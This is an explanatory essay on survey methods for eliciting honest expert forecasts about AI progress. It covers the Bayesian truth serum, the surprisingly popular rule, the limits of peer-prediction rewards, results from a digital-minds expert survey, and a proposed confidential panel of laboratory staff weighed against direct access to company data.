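Dražen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives their own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method then rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

In a hypothetical company, every employee knows that a secret training run was equally likely to succeed or fail. Each has also seen one small sign of how it went. If the run succeeded, 40 percent of staff saw an encouraging sign, and if it failed, only 10 percent did. A survey asks them whether the run succeeded.

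An employee who saw an encouraging sign should put the chance of success at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent, and answer yes. That employee should also expect 34 percent of colleagues to answer yes (80 percent of 40 plus 20 percent of 10). An employee who saw a discouraging sign should put the chance at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40 percent, answer no, and expect 22 percent of colleagues to answer yes.

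| | If the run succeeded | If the run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who say yes | 40% | 10% |
| Average prediction of that share | 27% | 23% |
| Majority answer | No | No |
| Answer more common than predicted | Yes | No |
| Truth-serum score for saying yes | 0.42 | −0.83 |
| Truth-serum score for saying no | −0.20 | 0.16 |

Most respondents say no whether or not the run succeeded, so a majority vote can't distinguish the two cases. But the share who say yes is higher than predicted only if the run succeeded.

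The scores in the last two rows are the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the average predicted share, where the average is a geometric mean. Prelec adds a second component for the quality of each person's prediction, which is

α × Σ *x*<sub>k</sub> ln(*y*<sub>k</sub> / *x*<sub>k</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>k</sub> is the actual share of respondents who gave answer *k*, *y*<sub>k</sub> is the share the person predicted, and α sets how much predictions count. The prediction term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, so it rewards honest predictions.

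Employees choose their answers without knowing which column they are in. An employee who saw an encouraging sign expects 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17 from saying yes and −0.12 from saying no. An employee who saw a discouraging sign expects −0.33 from saying yes and 0.02 from saying no. Each therefore does best by telling the truth if the others do too.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to find the right answer rather than to pay people. Their rule chooses the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes and expected nearly everybody to agree. Those who said no, probably because they knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outvoted. Yes was therefore less popular than predicted, and the rule correctly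 picked no.

The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It cut errors by 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge, where most predicted votes were close to an even split and so gave the rule little information.

The artwork example is closest to AI forecasting. Each professional knew that expensive pieces are rare and took that into account. A single professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time, because voting counted the same background fact once for every voter. A survey of AI researchers has the same problem if they all start from the same published trend.

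These results come from questions whose answers some respondents already knew. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can find only the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence. If nobody knows when HLMI will arrive, the surprisingly popular date is still a guess.

The theory behind both methods also assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs and draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. AI experts don't, even when they work together. The original truth serum needs a large group and a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't be used for a question that lets people enter any year.

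*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeats Prelec's warning that honest and dishonest answers earn almost the same score in two cases. The first is when people already know how common each answer is. AI Impacts and LEAP publish their medians, so respondents to the next round can look up roughly what their peers will say, which shrinks the reward for honesty. The second is when people give the same answer for different reasons. For example, two researchers might both say 2040, one because of trends in computing power and the other because of slow progress in robotics.

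### How peer rewards can pay for a shared mood

The simplest way to reward an answer that nobody can check is to pay people when they agree. In the invented company, an employee who saw an encouraging sign expects only 34 percent of colleagues to say yes. If the survey pays for matching a random colleague, that employee should say no. Everyone else should also say no, so the answers carry no information. Lehmann gives the example of labelling a photograph of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the exact species but doubts that others will is better off writing "lynx".

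The truth serum avoids this problem but has another. Suppose the encouraging sign is just a cheerful mood, unrelated to the training run. After a successful product launch, 40 percent of staff are in this mood, and after a flop, 10 percent are. Staff answer the question about the run according to their mood, and everyone knows how common the mood is in each case. Every number in the table stays the same. "Yes" is again surprisingly popular after a good launch, and the people who said it again score higher, but the survey result reflects only how the launch went.

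*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves a general version of this point. Its main example is students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but counting its spelling mistakes takes very little. If all the students grade by spelling, they agree with one another and earn their rewards without reading the essays. The proof covers schemes that work for any group of three or more, use only the respondents' own reports, and don't require the organiser to know in advance how the evidence is distributed. No such scheme can guarantee that everyone will always earn at least as much from honest, careful grading as from a shortcut. The proof doesn't cover the original truth serum, which in theory needs an infinite number of respondents, but the example of the cheerful staff shows that the serum can't separate mood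 from fact either.

Gao and colleagues propose that when students grade essays, a trusted grader should also check a few of the essays at random. Students are paid for agreeing with the trusted grader on those essays and receive a flat fee for the rest. Gao and colleagues found that this scheme needs fewer checks than one that combines spot checks with rewards based on other students' grades. An AI survey can use the scheme for questions that resolve soon, but not for questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

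Peer rewards sometimes work in experiments. Lehmann describes a trial with 1,284 people in which reciprocal scoring produced more accurate forecasts than no incentive, and almost as accurate as scoring against the truth. However, participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, whom they may have expected to be close to the truth. People with private information that superforecasters lacked would have had less reason to report it. In another experiment, players of a simple repeated game quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid well, and people who received a flat fee were more honest.

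Most tests of the truth serum have not tested its mathematics, because researchers usually tell respondents that honesty will earn them the most without explaining how the scoring works. That statement alone has a large effect. In one study, people who had to hand over the money donated 44 percent of their earnings, while people asked hypothetically said they would give 77 percent. When people asked hypothetically were also told that truthful answers scored best, they said 47 percent. In another experiment, people saw their scores without the statement, and their answers also became more accurate over time. Still, Lehmann judges the evidence for the truth serum and similar mechanisms too weak to recommend using them yet. The statement also isn't always true, since it depends on everyone else being honest, and a panel of machine-learning engineers would probably look up the formula and find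 this out.

### Peer forecasts in the digital-minds survey

In the digital-minds survey, conducted in February and March 2025, a small group of experts predicted other respondents' answers. After estimating how likely it was that computers with subjective experience would exist by 2040, participants predicted the median answer of their own expertise group. They also predicted their group's median answer to a question about how many citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one.

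| Group | Members | Predicted chance by 2040 | Actual group median | Predicted share of believers | Actual group median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% | 53.9% | 57.5% |
| Digital-minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% | 46.6% | 55% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% | 61.7% | 66% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% | 57.5% | 64% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% | not reported | not reported |

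Only the AI group's 18-point error on the first question was statistically significant, though the two smallest groups were too small to test. All four groups guessed too low on public belief, but none by a significant amount.

Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the AI group's error. Its members may have thought they knew something their peers did not, or assumed that others were more conservative. Social pressure may keep people from saying that digital minds could come soon, which would make that opinion look rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds early, and participants may not have allowed for this, though one did cite self-selection as a reason to expect high answers from digital-minds researchers.

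Four of the five groups predicted between 30 and 33 percent, while their actual medians ranged from 15 to 50 percent. Another possible explanation is that participants applied the same rough idea of what experts think to whichever group they were in. If so, the philosophers looked well informed about their peers only because their median happened to be close to that shared guess.

Treating the 18 points as a surprisingly popular answer and raising the forecast would be a mistake. The surprisingly popular method works on votes between fixed answers, whereas these figures are medians of probabilities. It would also give contradictory advice, because the AI group was more confident than its members had predicted and the forecasters were less confident than they had predicted.

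Caviola and Saad based pay partly on accuracy on these two questions, which gave participants a reason to take them seriously. They also tested whether participants who predicted their peers well answered the other questions differently. Of about 50 correlations, four were significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Better peer forecasters tended to expect faster growth in digital minds after the first one. But according to the survey report, someone can predict peers well by guessing who was invited, so this skill is little evidence that their own forecasts are right.

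Questions about how peers will answer are still easy to add to a survey, and they can be a useful diagnostic because they show whether respondents think they are in a minority. On a panel of lab staff, people who expected disagreement and turned out to be right would be worth studying further.

### A panel that could separate the explanations

A better survey would have to record who knew what before anybody learned the outcome. One proposed design, which nobody has carried out in full, would spend at least three years following perhaps 200 laboratory staff from several companies and 200 outsiders with similar training and publications.

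| Feature | Comparison it allows | Result that would suggest private information | Result that would suggest something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel, including people who have accepted a job but not started it | The same person before and after gaining access | Accuracy improves after they start | Forecasts were just as high before they started |
| Access recorded for every question | The same person on questions with and without inside knowledge | More accurate only where they have seen something | Equally optimistic on both |
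| Financial stake recorded in broad bands | People with similar access and different stakes | Stake makes no difference | Larger stakes go with higher forecasts that are no more accurate |
| Named or anonymous version assigned at random | The same kind of person with and without an audience | Little difference | Named answers lean towards the company's view |
| Reasons sealed and opened later | Reasons given at the time and facts published since | A specific unpublished fact that later proves true | General impressions, or facts that were already public |

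Recording whether respondents have seen unpublished results relevant to each question matters more than recording where they work. Respondents would report this before answering, without saying what the results were. Suppose laboratory staff forecast 12 points above the public on questions where they have seen such results, and 9 points above it on questions where they haven't. Their general optimism explains about 9 of the 12 points, and inside knowledge can explain only about 3. If the survey had recorded only employers, an analyst would have attributed all 12 points to working at a laboratory.

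Most questions should concern published measurements and resolve within three to twelve months. Some should be about the respondent's own company, some about its rivals and some about the field. The panel should also answer a few long-range questions, such as the one about HLMI, to show whether people who prove accurate on short-range questions give different long-range forecasts from the rest. Each long-range question should have two or more wordings, assigned at random.

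Randomly assigning whether staff answer under their own names would produce results soonest, because researchers could compare the two sets of answers without waiting for outcomes. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and 100 people get each version of one question, researchers could reliably detect a gap of about 10 points. If 200 people answer 20 questions each and are randomly reassigned for every question, researchers could detect a gap of about 2 points, as long as the remaining noise is independent. They would still need the outcomes to learn which version was closer to the truth, because staff answering under their own names might exaggerate or might leave out something they were afraid to reveal.

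Tests of accuracy take longer. A panel that answers 20 questions a month would reach 250 in just over a year. But if each month's questions depend on the same few model releases and carry only as much information as five independent questions, the panel would need more than four years to collect the equivalent of 250 independent questions.

To seal a forecast, a respondent writes it down with the reason for it, and a trustee keeps both secret until an agreed date. This keeps the forecast from influencing investors, rivals or other panellists in the meantime. The trustee can immediately publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a word, so that readers can later check that the respondent did not rewrite the forecast. The trustee has to publish every sealed forecast on the agreed date, because a respondent who seals both "yes" and "no" could otherwise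 reveal only the one that came true.

Nobody can use a forecast while it is sealed. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the panel's combined answers at once and withhold individual answers and reasons for a year.

Paying staff for accurate forecasts about their own company's launch is uncomfortably close to buying confidential information. It also rewards anyone who can move the launch date to match their forecast. The panel could pay for accuracy only on questions whose outcomes the respondent can't influence, and pay a flat fee for the rest.

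### Confidentiality and small numbers

Even without names, a few details can identify someone. If a panel of 200 staff from four companies records each person's employer, one of three levels of access and one of three bands of financial stake, there are 36 possible combinations, with an average of five to six people in each. A manager who knew roughly who had joined the panel could guess who most of them were.

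Averages can also reveal individual answers. Suppose the panel reports that five people on one team gave an average of 60 percent. One of them leaves, and a corrected report gives an average of 55 percent for the remaining four. The total has fallen from 300 to 220, so the person who left must have said 80 percent.

Surveys usually protect respondents' anonymity by publishing no figure for fewer than about ten people and by combining results from different companies. This hides the respondents most worth hearing from, since the team that has run a model may have only five members. A trustee could compute their accuracy privately and publish only the comparison, for example that respondents with access to the model were more accurate than a trend extrapolation by a certain margin across 80 questions. Readers would have to trust the trustee's calculation or appoint a second person to repeat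 it.

Small groups also make estimates unstable. The digital-minds survey had seven professional forecasters, so replacing two of them could have moved their median noticeably. A panel can partly make up for this by asking the same people many questions. This gives a better estimate of how well those people forecast, but doesn't show that other staff at their companies would do as well.

Laboratories would have to agree to this procedure, because an employee who writes a trade secret in a sealed envelope has still disclosed it to a trustee. A company with publicly traded shares might also have legal reasons to object. Without permission, the panel could ask employees only for probabilities and whether they have access to private information. It would also attract the staff least worried about their employer's reaction, who may be unusual in other ways. If the company does give permission,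 employees may suspect that it will see their answers.

### Surveys and direct access

An outside reviewer with access to company data, as METR had at Anthropic, can avoid much of this problem by looking up an unreleased model's score instead of asking an engineer how impressive it seems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same argument about measuring how far AI has automated AI research. It recommends that laboratories track this themselves, in standard formats they could share if necessary, and considers outsiders' inferences from indirect signs far less reliable. To overcome companies' reluctance to share such figures, it suggests voluntary industry commitments or an arrangement brokered by government.

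| | Panel survey | Direct access to company data |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether a claim is true | Only after the outcome is known | Yes, where records exist |
| Covers several companies at once | Yes, if staff agree to answer | Only those that admit a reviewer |
| Captures judgement that nobody has written down | Yes | Partly, through interviews |
| Shows how widely staff disagree | Yes | Only among those interviewed |
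| Can run every month | Yes | Yes, with automatic reporting, but a full review takes weeks |
| Main way a company can distort it | Pressure on staff | Choice of what to show and what to publish |

Access to internal files works best for facts about the present. A file can show that a model scored 70 last week, but it may not show that the team thinks the approach is nearly exhausted, or that three senior researchers privately expect the next training run to disappoint. A survey can reveal these opinions. It also gives probabilities for events that no file records yet, such as management postponing a launch.

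Speed affects the choice too. The same RAND report warns that annual assessments would come too late if transformative AI systems appear in the late 2020s. Its list of signs to track continuously includes researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. A short monthly poll could collect those accounts between full reviews, and a sudden change in the answers would show reviewers what to examine.

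Researchers could also use the two methods to check each other. A panel could ask staff about facts the company has already recorded, such as the best internal model's current score on a named test or the share of last month's experiments that AI agents designed. The reviewer would look up the correct answers and score the staff's estimates the same week. This would apply Gao and colleagues' trusted grader to a laboratory and give researchers scored questions without waiting for a public release. It would also show how much staff know. If engineers outside the relevant team estimated the model's test score no better than outsiders did, there would be little reason to give their forecasts extra weight because of where they work.
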